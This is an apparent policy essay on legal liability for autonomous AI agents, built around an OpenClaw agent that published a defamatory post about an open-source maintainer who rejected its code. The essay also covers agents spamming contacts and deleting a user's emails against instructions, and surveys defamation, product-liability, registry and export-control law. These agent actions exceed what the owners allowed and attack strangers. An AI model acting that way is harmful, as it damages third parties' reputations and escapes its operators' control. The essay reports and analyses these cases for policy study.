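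The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. They called the project a "social experiment" to test whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had run OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. They had told it to find bugs, fix them and blog often about its work. When it told them someone had commented, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

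The operator said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before it appeared. Afterwards they told the agent to act more professionally and left it running for six days, without explaining why. They also published its "soul" document, the file that describes an OpenClaw agent's character. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down when it was right. OpenClaw agents can edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the lines had appeared.

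Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instructions, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. These are informed guesses, because outsiders could see only the agent's public activity. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. There is no sign that he sued anyone.

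In an earlier, smaller incident, Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, gave OpenClaw access to his iMessage account, and the agent sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026).

### A claim against the operator

Shambaugh's most obvious claim would be for defamation. In most American states, a private person has to prove that the defendant published a false statement of fact about them, was at least negligent in doing so, and damaged their reputation. An opinion does not count, however unfair. A court would probably treat the charge of prejudice as an opinion, especially since Shambaugh had refused the code because an AI submitted it. He would need to find other statements in the post that were factually false and damaged his reputation.

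If the maintainer could show damage, he would have a fairly good case on duty, fault and causation. People who publish things about others have to take reasonable care over the facts. This operator let an agent with instructions to have strong opinions run its own blog, and told it not to ask before responding to people. If the operator had insisted on reading each post first, the attack would not have appeared, whether the operator or the agent wrote the combative lines in the soul document.

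The operator's best defence would be that nobody could have expected a coding agent to attack a person. That was plausible in February, when Shambaugh knew of no earlier case. It would be much less plausible from someone who set up a similar agent now.

Damage is the weakest part of the claim. Many readers sympathised with Shambaugh, and he has not reported losing work over the post, so a lawsuit might cost more than it brought in. The strangers who received Boyd's messages would have even less to claim, because an unwanted text message rarely causes a loss worth suing over, even if Boyd was arguably careless to give new, experimental software access to his contacts.

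### Other possible defendants

The damage is the same whoever the defendant is. The table gives an unofficial assessment of the other steps.

| Defendant | Duty and fault | Causation | Finding them and getting paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinberger, as author of the framework | Perhaps a duty to design it with care; the claimant must show that the design was unreasonable | Weak, because the operator chose the task, the blog and the lack of review | Easy to find, but only one person's money |
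| The foundation | Much the same for later incidents, with more knowledge of the danger; it did not exist in February | Weak for the same reason | Easy to find, with donors and staff |
| The author of a skill | Clear fault if the skill is malicious, harder to show if it is only badly written | Strong if the agent followed the skill's instructions; nothing suggests that a skill caused this attack | Often hidden behind a pseudonym |
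| The model provider | Perhaps a duty to build in safeguards | The claimant must show whose model wrote the post | Easy to find and usually able to pay |

The best argument against Steinberger concerns OpenClaw's default soul document, which told agents to have opinions and be resourceful, and told them they could change the file. Shambaugh suggests that an agent with these lines and a description of itself as a coding specialist might treat a refusal as an attack on its identity. A claimant could argue that a careful designer would have made agents ask before publishing anything about a named person. The MIT licence's disclaimer would not defeat this claim, because Shambaugh did not accept the licence by simply maintaining a different program. But strict product liability in the United States, which does not require proof of fault, mainly covers businesses that sell or distribute products,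 so it would be difficult to apply to a man giving away a personal project.

Model providers are more attractive defendants because they have money. Shambaugh writes that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to produce such an attack through their own websites, which suggests that safeguards were possible. To sue a provider, he would still have to find out which of the operator's models wrote the attack on him. If it was an open-weight model on a rented server, its developer may have had no contact with the operator.

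Section 230, a 1996 provision of American law, also protects online services from most liability for what other people write. It very likely covers GitHub, which hosted the agent's blog, but less clearly covers a company whose own model composed the text. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case over ChatGPT's false statement that the radio host Mark Walters had faced an embezzlement claim. The journalist who received the statement did not believe it, and Walters suffered no damage. Some readers did believe MJ Rathbun's post, so a court might treat it differently.

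### Should users answer for their agents?

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale Law School professors Ayres and Balkin make the case for concentrating on the operator. Much of the law depends on what somebody intended or knew. An AI program has no intentions in the human sense, so people could escape liability by letting a program act for them. They would judge the program's behaviour by an objective standard, such as what a reasonable person would have done, and hold the people behind it responsible.

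They give three grounds for doing so. People who use an AI should be responsible for what it does on their behalf, much as an employer is responsible for an employee. Users can also be at fault for training or supervising it badly. Anyone who offers a program to others must make it reasonably safe for ordinary use. On all three grounds, using a machine in place of a person should not reduce the care someone owes.

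For defamation, one essay compares a language model to a defectively designed product. Its designers would have to choose training material carefully, test the model, filter harmful output, and warn users about known problems. The user would have to write prompts with care and check the result before publishing it. The essay assumes that a human decides whether to publish. MJ Rathbun's operator had left that decision to the agent. By the same reasoning, this should weaken the operator's legal position.

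Li, an insurance actuary, writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that the basic principle is settled: AI agents are tools, and the law attributes their actions to their owners. Winston Ma, who teaches at New York University's law school, finds that OpenClaw fits traditional agency law well. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (2026), he points out that the user sets a goal, the agent chooses the method, and the user bears the consequences.

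The comparison with employees might not make the operator liable, though, because an employer is normally liable only for what employees do as part of their job. The operator could argue that they had "hired" a programmer and that attacking maintainers was not part of the job. Ayres and Balkin's second ground answers this argument better than their first, because the operator had barely supervised the agent, whatever its job was.

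A more serious objection concerns free speech. An American politician who sues for defamation has to prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Courts require this so that people are not afraid to criticise the powerful. Ayres and Balkin would require only reasonable care from those who design and run AI programs, because a program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. But the person who pays the damages is human. Somebody who uses an agent to publish criticism of a mayor could be more afraid of a lawsuit than somebody who types it, and courts might not accept that difference. (Shambaugh's claim would probably not raise this problem, because he was a private person when the agent attacked him.)

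Putting most of the cost on users may also be unfair, because they often understand the software less well than its designers do. Ayres and Balkin do give designers duties and expect AI companies to bear the cost of the risks they create. A company can raise its prices to cover that cost, but a volunteer who gives software away cannot, and might stop.

Some scholars doubt that the law should always treat agents as lacking intentions. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when to treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. The two approaches differ less in practice than they seem to, because Ayres and Balkin would also let courts presume that a program intends the foreseeable results of its actions. Gervais and Nay likewise deny that an AI must become a legal person before the law can treat its conduct as intentional.

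### California's ban on one defence

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026, six weeks before the attack on Shambaugh. It added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the rule narrow but targeted. It creates no new duty, so a claimant still needs an ordinary ground for suing. This is usually the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, which the California Legislature (2025) cites in its analysis of the bill. The claimant has to prove the lack of care, the damage, and that the first caused the second. The defendant may still dispute causation, or argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault.

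If California law applied, MJ Rathbun's operator could not use "I did not instruct it to attack" as a defence, but could argue that no reasonable person would have foreseen an attack. These arguments overlap considerably, because an agent's behaviour is often hard to predict because it is autonomous. Much will depend on how precisely a court expects someone to foresee the harm. Hardly anyone could have predicted this particular blog post, but it was easy to predict that an agent with a blog and no editor would eventually publish something false about somebody.

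*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, supports the broader view. It argues that developers of autonomous agents that injure people should not escape liability just because the exact chain of events was new or obscure. If courts disagree, defendants could bring back much of what the Californian rule excludes by arguing that the harm was unforeseeable.

The rule has no exemption for free software or hobbyists, so Steinberger could not blame the agent's autonomy either if a court decided that he had developed an AI and not just a framework that connects to one. He could still point to what the operator had done. The rule helps claimants most when they already have a defendant in court and can show that the defendant was careless.

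### The EU's new product liability rules

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a claimant does not need to prove carelessness. The manufacturer of a defective product is liable for the damage it causes, even if the manufacturer did everything reasonable to prevent it. The directive covers products first supplied commercially on or after 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the old rules. The original text said "after 9 December", but the EU corrected it in May.

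The directive expressly covers software, which its introductory notes say includes software used over the internet. This is broader than the Cyber Resilience Act, which usually excludes purely remote services. The directive also protects anyone harmed by a defective product, including strangers who never bought or used it.

The directive excludes free software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to the European Union's notes to the directive, a nonprofit's supply of free software should not, in principle, count as commercial. The OpenClaw foundation and the volunteers who send it code are therefore probably not liable under these rules. If a company builds the same code into a commercial product, the company, not the volunteers, is liable for defects in it. For example, if Microsoft sells Scout to a European family next year and a flaw in OpenClaw's code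 makes Scout wipe their photographs, the family could claim compensation from Microsoft.

Microsoft could not avoid liability through a contractual disclaimer or just by listing possible dangers. It would also remain liable for missing security updates while it controlled the software. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour stays liable when that behaviour causes harm, so a company gains little by arguing that the agent acted by itself. The family would have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But a court must presume the defect or the link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the family shows that it is likely.

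The directive covers only some kinds of damage. The examples assume that a defective commercial agent caused the harm.

| What the agent does | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the only copies of a family's photographs | Yes | Destruction of private data |
| Deletes a wedding photographer's client files | No | The data were for professional use |
| Turns off the heating in winter, so the pipes burst | Yes | Damage to private property |
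| Sends someone's savings to a criminal | Probably not | A purely financial loss |
| Leaks a customer's passport | No | A privacy breach, for which the GDPR has its own right to compensation |
| Publishes a false attack on a stranger | No, unless it causes a medically recognised psychological injury | Damage to reputation is not on the list |

Shambaugh's main complaint would therefore fall outside the directive even if the agent were commercial. Summer Yue could claim for her deleted emails only if she did not use the inbox for work and could not restore them for free. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out the gap in coverage for lost money, and notes that the bank JPMorgan leaves losses from an AI agent with the customer. For many people, such losses are the most likely kind of expensive damage from a personal agent.

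A business that assembles its own agent might also count as a manufacturer. The directive's definition includes someone who develops a product for their own use, and the rules can apply once a product is first used commercially, even if no one sells it. If the travel agency with 12 employees combined OpenClaw, a model and a few skills into a booking assistant, a customer could argue that the agency had made a new product. The agency would reply that it had only installed free software. The directive does not clearly settle this, and courts have not yet had a chance to rule on it.

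National governments must turn the directive into their own law, and not all of them are ready. Germany's parliament first debated a bill on 4 March, with entry into force planned for 9 December, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026). On 1 December, Nicolas (2026) reported in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the new rules would take effect as planned and cover apps and AI. In Austria, where Steinberger published OpenClaw, the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). An Austrian court cannot normally apply a directive directly against a private company, so until parliament acts, a victim there would depend on existing law, which the court must interpret in line with the directive as far as it can.

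None of this makes it easier to sue a careless private operator. In 2022 the European Commission proposed separate rules to help claimants get evidence and prove causation in ordinary fault claims about AI, but it withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament were divided in October over whether to bring such rules back. Those rules would help someone in Shambaugh's position more than the product rules would, provided he knew whom to sue.

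### Finding the operator

Nguyen and colleagues noted that the agent was the only identifiable actor in this case, and one cannot sue an agent. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), which summarizes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, describes this as a general problem. She tests five legal doctrines, including negligence and product liability, on agents with no identifiable developer or deployer, and all five fail because nobody is there to bear responsibility.

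An anonymous operator can sometimes be found. American courts let people sue an unnamed defendant and then demand account records from companies that might know who the defendant is. Judges usually want some evidence of a valid claim first, to protect people who have good reason to speak anonymously. Shambaugh could have sought records from GitHub, the agent's model providers and any company that rented out its virtual machine. The operator used several providers, which kept each from seeing all of the agent's activity but may also have left payment details with more of them. Shambaugh had found some clues about where the operator lived but chose not to publish them because he did not want a witch hunt.

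This takes months and a lawyer, and it fails if the operator used false details or ran everything at home. Several scholars therefore want agents to carry identification. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design from a workshop of 25 specialists in August:

- The operator registers the agent with an independent registry, which links it to a legally responsible person.
- The agent gets a pseudonymous identifier that, like a car's number plate, does not reveal the owner's name.
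- A website or business that deals with the agent can ignore the identifier, check that it exists, or ask for more details, depending on the risk.
- If the agent causes harm, the registry can disclose the owner through a proper legal process.

The companies involved could start a registry without a new law, but an operator who wants to stay hidden will not register. The scheme would have caught MJ Rathbun only if GitHub had refused to let unregistered agents submit code or publish a blog. GitHub's terms already make a human responsible for each automated account, but an email address is enough to open one. If GitHub required more from agents, some would pretend to be people, and GitHub might then have to make people prove they are human. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge this burden on ordinary users. They also warn that operators can copy, split and merge agents, so the registry would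 have to track each version's origins.

A registry that linked personal agents to their owners would pose a considerable privacy risk, because it would attract criminals and curious governments even if a neutral third party held the names. Hadfield and colleagues would limit what the registry collects and who can use it. Exempting most agents would be safer still. US drone rules are a reasonable model. Hobbyists do not have to register drones under 250 grams, and registering heavier ones costs $5 for three years. An agent that only sorts its owner's email could likewise be exempt. If an agent publishes under its own name, writes to strangers or spends money, its operator would have to get it an identifier before connecting it to the services it needs for this.

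Rajagopalan proposes a wider system, based partly on the rules for ships, aircraft and driverless cars. It would also require operators to show that they can pay damages and let authorities suspend an agent. Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, also argues for registration, because ordinary liability law cannot work without a way to identify who is responsible. Such systems are harder to run for agents, which anyone can copy in seconds, than for aircraft, which are large, expensive and need somewhere to land.

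### Paying the claim

Even an operator who can be identified may be unable to pay damages. A student who runs an agent on an old laptop, for instance, could owe someone €50,000. Compulsory insurance solves much of this problem for cars, and some existing policies might unintentionally cover an agent's mistakes. But American home insurance typically covers injuries and property damage, and includes defamation only as an extra.

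Insurers do not yet know what to charge. Li explains that an agent may behave differently each time and that it is often difficult to reconstruct what it did and why. If one agent in 10,000 caused a €20,000 claim each year, the average cost would be €2 per agent, before the insurer's expenses, but nobody has good enough data to say whether the real cost is closer to €2 or €200. At €200, many hobbyists would give up or ignore the rule, and those who ignored it would probably include the careless operators it is meant for. Insurers could charge less for agents that keep full logs and need approval before they contact strangers.

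A company created for the agent would not solve the problem either. Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina and Delaware are considering new kinds of companies for AI agents to run. Such a company would give claimants someone to sue, but its human owners could avoid liability by leaving it without assets. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to require the company to hold insurance or a minimum amount of money.

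A compensation fund could help people who cannot get compensation through a lawsuit or insurance. EU countries already have bodies that compensate victims of uninsured and unidentified drivers. The product liability directive also allows governments to set up schemes, preferably funded without public money, for people who cannot get compensation because nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent. That provision applies only to the kinds of damage the directive covers, and it may not include free software at all, but governments could create a broader fund under national law.

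Regulators could pay for a compensation fund with a small charge on model subscriptions and API use, which would spare the volunteers who write the framework. The charge would also fall on people who never run an agent, while people who run open-weight models at home would pay nothing. The fund would need a limit for each claim and a way to check that an agent really caused the loss, since there would often be no operator to question. It would suit losses such as a deleted archive or a burst pipe better than a damaged reputation. For the damage to his reputation, Shambaugh had asked only that someone switch the agent off and that GitHub keep a public record of what the agent had done.

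## Restricting the publication of code: encryption, 1991–2000

Fines and damages come after someone has downloaded an agent and misused it. A government might prefer to stop people from publishing dangerous code. The United States tried this in the 1990s with encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them.

Americans could freely write and use encryption at home, but they needed a licence to export it. Officials treated posting code on the internet as an export because foreigners could download it. Until 1996 the State Department classified encryption software as a munition, on the same list as tanks and missiles. The government feared that strong encryption would stop its agencies from reading the messages of foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers.

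### PGP and the three-year investigation

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer and anti-nuclear activist, wrote an encryption program for ordinary people and gave it away. He named it Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) after a grocery shop in one of his favourite radio shows, according to Hidden Heroes' *The Crypto Wars*. That June somebody posted it on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, and copies spread abroad.

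Federal prosecutors spent three years investigating the export. Zimmermann maintained that he had not put PGP on the internet, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped* reported that his lawyer, Philip Dubois, said he had only given it to friends, as "a political statement" about privacy. In January 1996 the prosecutors closed the case without charges. Their two-sentence letter, reproduced in Dubois's *News Release*, gave no reason. The prosecutor, William Keane, warned against concluding that "the Internet is now free for export", according to McCullagh's *Re* (1996).

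As a result, no court decided whether giving away such a program could be a crime. A conviction would have been difficult, because anyone with a copy could have sent it abroad.

Meanwhile, MIT Press had published PGP's source code, the version that programmers write and read, as a book. The export rules did not cover printed code, so a foreigner could buy the book, scan it and rebuild the program. phreak.fm (2026) estimates that this would have taken hours, which seems optimistic. Volunteers in Europe reportedly spent more than 1,000 hours scanning and rebuilding a later version in 1997, mostly because scanning introduces errors and even a few can break a program. But they only had to do it once, because everyone could then download the result.

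The export rules had far more effect on companies than on a free program with no accountable vendor, which spread anyway. Netscape and Microsoft had sales to lose and could not ignore the licensing system, so for years they gave foreign customers browsers with much weaker encryption. Many browsers and websites still supported the weak encryption after the rules ended, and in 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick them into using it.

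### Bernstein's four pages of code

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court. He had written Snuffle, an encryption program that filled fewer than four printed pages, partly as a protest. The government controlled encryption but not hash functions, which turn data into a short digital fingerprint, and Bernstein wanted to show how easily one could build encryption from a hash function. He left the hash function out of Snuffle, so the code could not encrypt anything until somebody added one.

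The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a licence to publish the code, a set of instructions in plain English and his academic paper. (It later dropped the claim about the paper.) He sued. In late 1996 President Clinton moved the controls on civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, which kept most of them.

People who say that code is speech usually have in mind *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided for Bernstein by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code, unlike an equation, can operate a computer, but Fletcher did not accept that this removed all constitutional protection.

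The main problem was the licensing system, because the First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to require permission before someone publishes. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export conflicted with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but they could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge the final decision in court.

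Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, arguing that most people who download encryption code want to use it and will never read it, so exporting it is usually more like supplying a tool than publishing an article. Judge Myron Bright, who voted with Fletcher, acknowledged that Nelson's argument had some merit and suggested that the Supreme Court review the question.

Even the majority stressed that its ruling was narrow. It wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and it did not decide whether object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, is protected.

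### An opinion without legal force

The ruling lasted less than five months. In a brief order dated 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion after a majority of its active judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999), so the opinion no longer bound any court.

The larger panel never decided the case, because the government changed the rules on 14 January 2000. People could now publish encryption source code on the internet without waiting for a licence, as long as they notified the government. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back to the trial court in April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel dismissed it in 2003 for lack of standing, because Bernstein could not show that the new rules threatened him personally. She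 relied on the government's assurances about how it would apply the rules, and invited him to return if the government ever made a concrete threat, according to a news report on Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to.

Bernstein's lawsuit, which supporters often credit with the change in the rules, probably helped, since the government had lost at every stage until the rehearing. But software companies had also complained for years that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and strong encryption was already available abroad.

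In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) notes that other courts have widely cited the opinion even though it has no legal force. In his view, it supports only the claim that something can be speech even though it is code. Whether a particular rule restricts the ideas in the code or only its function is a separate question. He also quotes the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who pointed out that almost any object conveys information about itself. A padlock, for example, shows how it works, but nobody considers it speech for that reason.

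### Junger and the skeleton key

The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is better authority because the court never withdrew it, and it binds federal trial courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Peter Junger taught computer law in Ohio and wanted to put encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but would need one for an electronic copy if it contained controlled code.

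The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the question of whether the export rules were unconstitutional back to the trial court, because the government had just changed them. The judges wrote that a court should consider what the code can do when it weighs the government's reasons for a restriction, and that national security can sometimes outweigh free speech. But the government must show that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it "in a direct and material way".

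A year later, the government's side won a case about a program that unlocked DVDs. In 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two others created DeCSS, which removed the encryption that film studios put on DVDs to prevent copying. They apparently wanted to watch films on Linux, a free operating system that had no licensed DVD player, but the program also let people copy films. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted the code with an article about it. Eight studios sued him under a 1998 copyright law that bans trafficking in tools for breaking such encryption.

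In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that computer code can be speech, and that even object code could qualify, since experienced programmers can read some of it. It still upheld an order that barred Corley from posting DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs. The court reasoned that someone must read a recipe and decide to follow it before it has any effect, but a program can act after a single click from someone who understands none of it. It compared DeCSS to a skeleton key, and said the government may ban trafficking in keys that open jail cells even if some of the keys carry a slogan.

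The order also barred Corley from knowingly linking to other sites in order to spread the program. Hundreds of websites had already posted DeCSS, and the courts accepted the restriction even though it could not remove the code from the internet. The trial judge acknowledged that the program remained widely available but hoped the decision would discourage others.

### The test for a rule on agent code

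The Supreme Court has never decided how the First Amendment applies to a ban on publishing software. A rule against publishing an agent framework would probably have to pass these steps:

1. Does the rule restrict something that people use to communicate? Source code normally meets this condition, so the First Amendment applies.
2. Does the rule target the ideas in the code or what the code does? If it targets ideas, the government needs a compelling reason and must choose the least restrictive method. If it targets function, the government needs a substantial reason unrelated to suppressing ideas, and must not restrict substantially more speech than necessary.
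3. Can the government show that the harm is real and that the rule would reduce it?
4. Does anybody need permission before publishing? If so, the law should give officials clear criteria and a short deadline, and allow a quick appeal to a court. The government may also have to go to court itself to block publication, though judges disagree about this.

The safeguards in the last step come from older Supreme Court cases about film censorship and newspaper vending boxes. Those cases are still valid, so the safeguards do not depend on the withdrawn Bernstein opinion. A court would only have to decide, as Fletcher did in that opinion, that the safeguards also cover licences for code.

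Two later Supreme Court decisions affect the second step. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Court struck down a Massachusetts ban on standing near abortion clinic entrances because the state had not seriously tried less restrictive methods. In 2025, however, it upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, and gave considerable weight to the government's judgement about national security. The outcome may therefore depend on whether the government presents agents as a consumer safety problem or as a threat to national security.

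### A ban on the code

If Congress banned publishing source code that lets a language model run commands on a computer, a court would probably apply the more lenient standard in the second step, because the ban would target what the code does. The government would have a substantial reason for the ban and could easily show real harm, since OpenClaw agents have already deleted a researcher's email and publicly attacked a stranger.

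The ban would probably still fail because it would restrict too much. The copyright law in Corley's case applied to tools that people design or market mainly for breaking digital locks, or that have little other commercial use, but OpenClaw has many lawful uses. The ban would also cover tutorials, university courses and research papers on making agents safer, because a programmer can write a basic agent in fewer than 100 lines. The government would have to explain why it had not first tried rules for the businesses that run agents.

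A narrower ban would have a much better chance. A law against distributing skills that copy a user's passwords and send them to a criminal would affect few honest people, because such skills have little legitimate use. It would need an exception for researchers who study malicious code.

A licensing system would be harder to defend, and it would not suit this software. If officials took 90 days to approve a release, OpenClaw's maintainers would finish about 40 more in that time at their pace before version 2.0. Users would be waiting for security fixes that already existed. An exemption for urgent fixes would help, but somebody would have to decide which changes were urgent.

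These limits protect publishers in the United States. A fork's owner in Vienna probably has no First Amendment rights against the American government, but an American ban would be hard to enforce against them anyway. European law also protects freedom of expression, though it generally allows necessary and proportionate restrictions.

### A required safety default

Suppose instead that anyone who distributes a ready-to-install agent framework had to ship it with two settings turned on. One would run commands in a sandbox, and the other would make the framework ask the user before deleting files or sending messages. The user could turn both off.

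This rule would be much easier to defend because it concerns what the program does when somebody installs it, and leaves the maintainers free to publish any idea, including instructions for turning the settings off. The government could also test whether the rule works by sending the same malicious emails to agents with and without the default settings and counting how many leaked data.

The software itself would have to enforce the settings, because a model can fail to follow a written instruction, as Summer Yue's agent did. If the framework had blocked all deletions until she clicked a button, her emails would have been safer.

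Developers could object that the rule compels speech, because it makes them write code they do not want to write. The objection is fairly strong for somebody who posts an experiment for others to study, and weaker for an organisation that distributes an assistant to millions of people. Congress could reduce the problem by covering only installable packages and exempting code published for study or discussion. The line would not be perfectly clear, because an installable package often contains readable source code.

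The rule would have more serious practical limits than legal ones, because anyone who forks the software could remove the settings. But many people never change a program's defaults, and a law could require the foundation to set better ones.

### Published code under today's export rules

American export rules now mostly leave published software alone. If anyone can obtain a program without restriction, for example from a public website, it normally falls outside the Commerce Department's export regulations. Some encryption code still requires a notice to the government. OpenClaw's code is on GitHub, so Commerce would probably have to rewrite its rules before it could demand a licence for it. (Its June 2026 order to Anthropic concerned access to hosted models, not published code.)

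The government has made the same exception for AI models. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced controls on the weights of some advanced models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the controls excluded any model whose weights were public. The Trump administration abandoned the controls in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

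An article in Just Security argued against extending export controls to open models because the controls would be porous and would disrupt innovation. It recommended assessing each model's risks and choosing a suitable way to release it. In 2026 some American officials suggested restricting Chinese open models, and the industry campaigned against the idea. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that the campaign went too far. It says that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks.

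Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Before publication, a single company holds the weights, and an authority can deal with that company. Afterwards, a government can still control physical goods such as chips, or deal with businesses that rent out computing power, but it cannot control the copies on people's own machines. OpenClaw's code has already been published, and its users need no special chips to run it.

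Commentators also disagree about whether weights are speech at all. Rozenshtein thinks that they generally are not, because even an expert cannot understand billions of numbers by reading them. Another essay in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that language models have a strong claim to the highest level of protection because they are models of human expression. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but would build free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. That seems prudent, since deadlines and appeals would be useful even if courts decided that weights were not speech. OpenClaw's code is a simpler case because people can read it.

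### China's draft list

China is drawing a similar distinction. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export control list. The draft would ban exports of 14 and restrict the other 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reported that the banned items include core technology for AI agents that serve national defence, critical information infrastructure or core government work. Ordinary personal assistants do not fall into any of these categories.

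According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which suggests that a developer might still need a licence to publish restricted technology for the first time. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reported that the draft also distinguishes between transferring a technology and giving people access to a service that uses it. The American order in June did nearly the opposite by restricting access to a service.

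The list is still a draft, although exporters have had to register some transfers in advance since the day it was published. China could use the list to stop a new agent framework from leaving the country, but not to recall OpenClaw, which began in Austria and already has thousands of copies abroad.

### How far the comparison goes

Encryption is a good guide to how agent code would spread after a ban. People copied PGP and DeCSS faster than anyone could remove them, and OpenClaw already has thousands of forks. Foreign developers, including companies such as Tencent, would also keep developing agents, as cryptographers outside the United States did with encryption. The lawful uses of agents matter as much as those of encryption, which now protects nearly every online payment. If the American government had suppressed encryption, criminals could have stolen card numbers much more easily.

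However, encryption and OpenClaw cause harm in different ways. Encryption worried the government because it kept users' communications private, as they wanted. In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but let the authorities obtain a copy of the key. This safeguard made the product worse for its owner, and hardly anyone bought it. OpenClaw is dangerous largely because it fails to do what its owner wants, so many owners would benefit from a safer version. They would be less likely to remove a safeguard that stops an agent from deleting their email, provided it didn't interrupt them too often.

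Agents also act on other people's systems. PGP encrypted messages on its user's own computer, whereas an agent can place orders, submit code to a project or publish an attack on a stranger. This gives the government a stronger reason to regulate agents. It also gives shops, banks and websites a chance to refuse them, which nobody could do with a program that ran entirely on its owner's computer.

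Most OpenClaw agents need a model provider, which PGP did not. This makes a ban on publication harder to justify, because a court could ask why the government had not gone to the providers first. That objection would be weaker if more people ran their agents on open-weight models at home, since those agents would be almost as hard to stop as PGP.

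## Sanctions and prosecutions: Tornado Cash, 2022 onwards

A government that lets people publish a program can still forbid them to use it, or prosecute the people behind it. The United States did both with Tornado Cash, free software that hides where cryptocurrency came from.

### A mixer that nobody can switch off

Tornado Cash runs on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a public record of transactions that thousands of computers maintain together. Anyone can see how much each Ethereum address has sent and where. The record doesn't give the owner's name, but anybody who learns that an address is yours can look up every payment you have made from it. A mixer breaks this trail in three steps:

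1. You send a fixed amount, such as 1 ether (Ethereum's currency), to a shared pool, along with a code calculated from a secret number.
2. Later you submit a mathematical proof that you know the secret behind one of the deposits, without revealing which one.
3. The pool checks the proof and pays 1 ether to a new address that you have chosen.

All deposits in a pool are the same size, so an observer can't use the amount to link a withdrawal to a deposit. If you are the only depositor, the mixer hides nothing. If there are 1,000 depositors, an observer has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing which deposit was yours.

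The pools are smart contracts, programs on the blockchain that run automatically when somebody sends them a request. The developers released them in 2019 and could change them until 2020, when they permanently gave up that ability. People still controlled other parts of the project, including its website and a registry of relayers. A relayer pays the network's fee for a withdrawal and keeps a small amount in return, so the new address needs no money of its own.

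### The sanctions and the intermediaries

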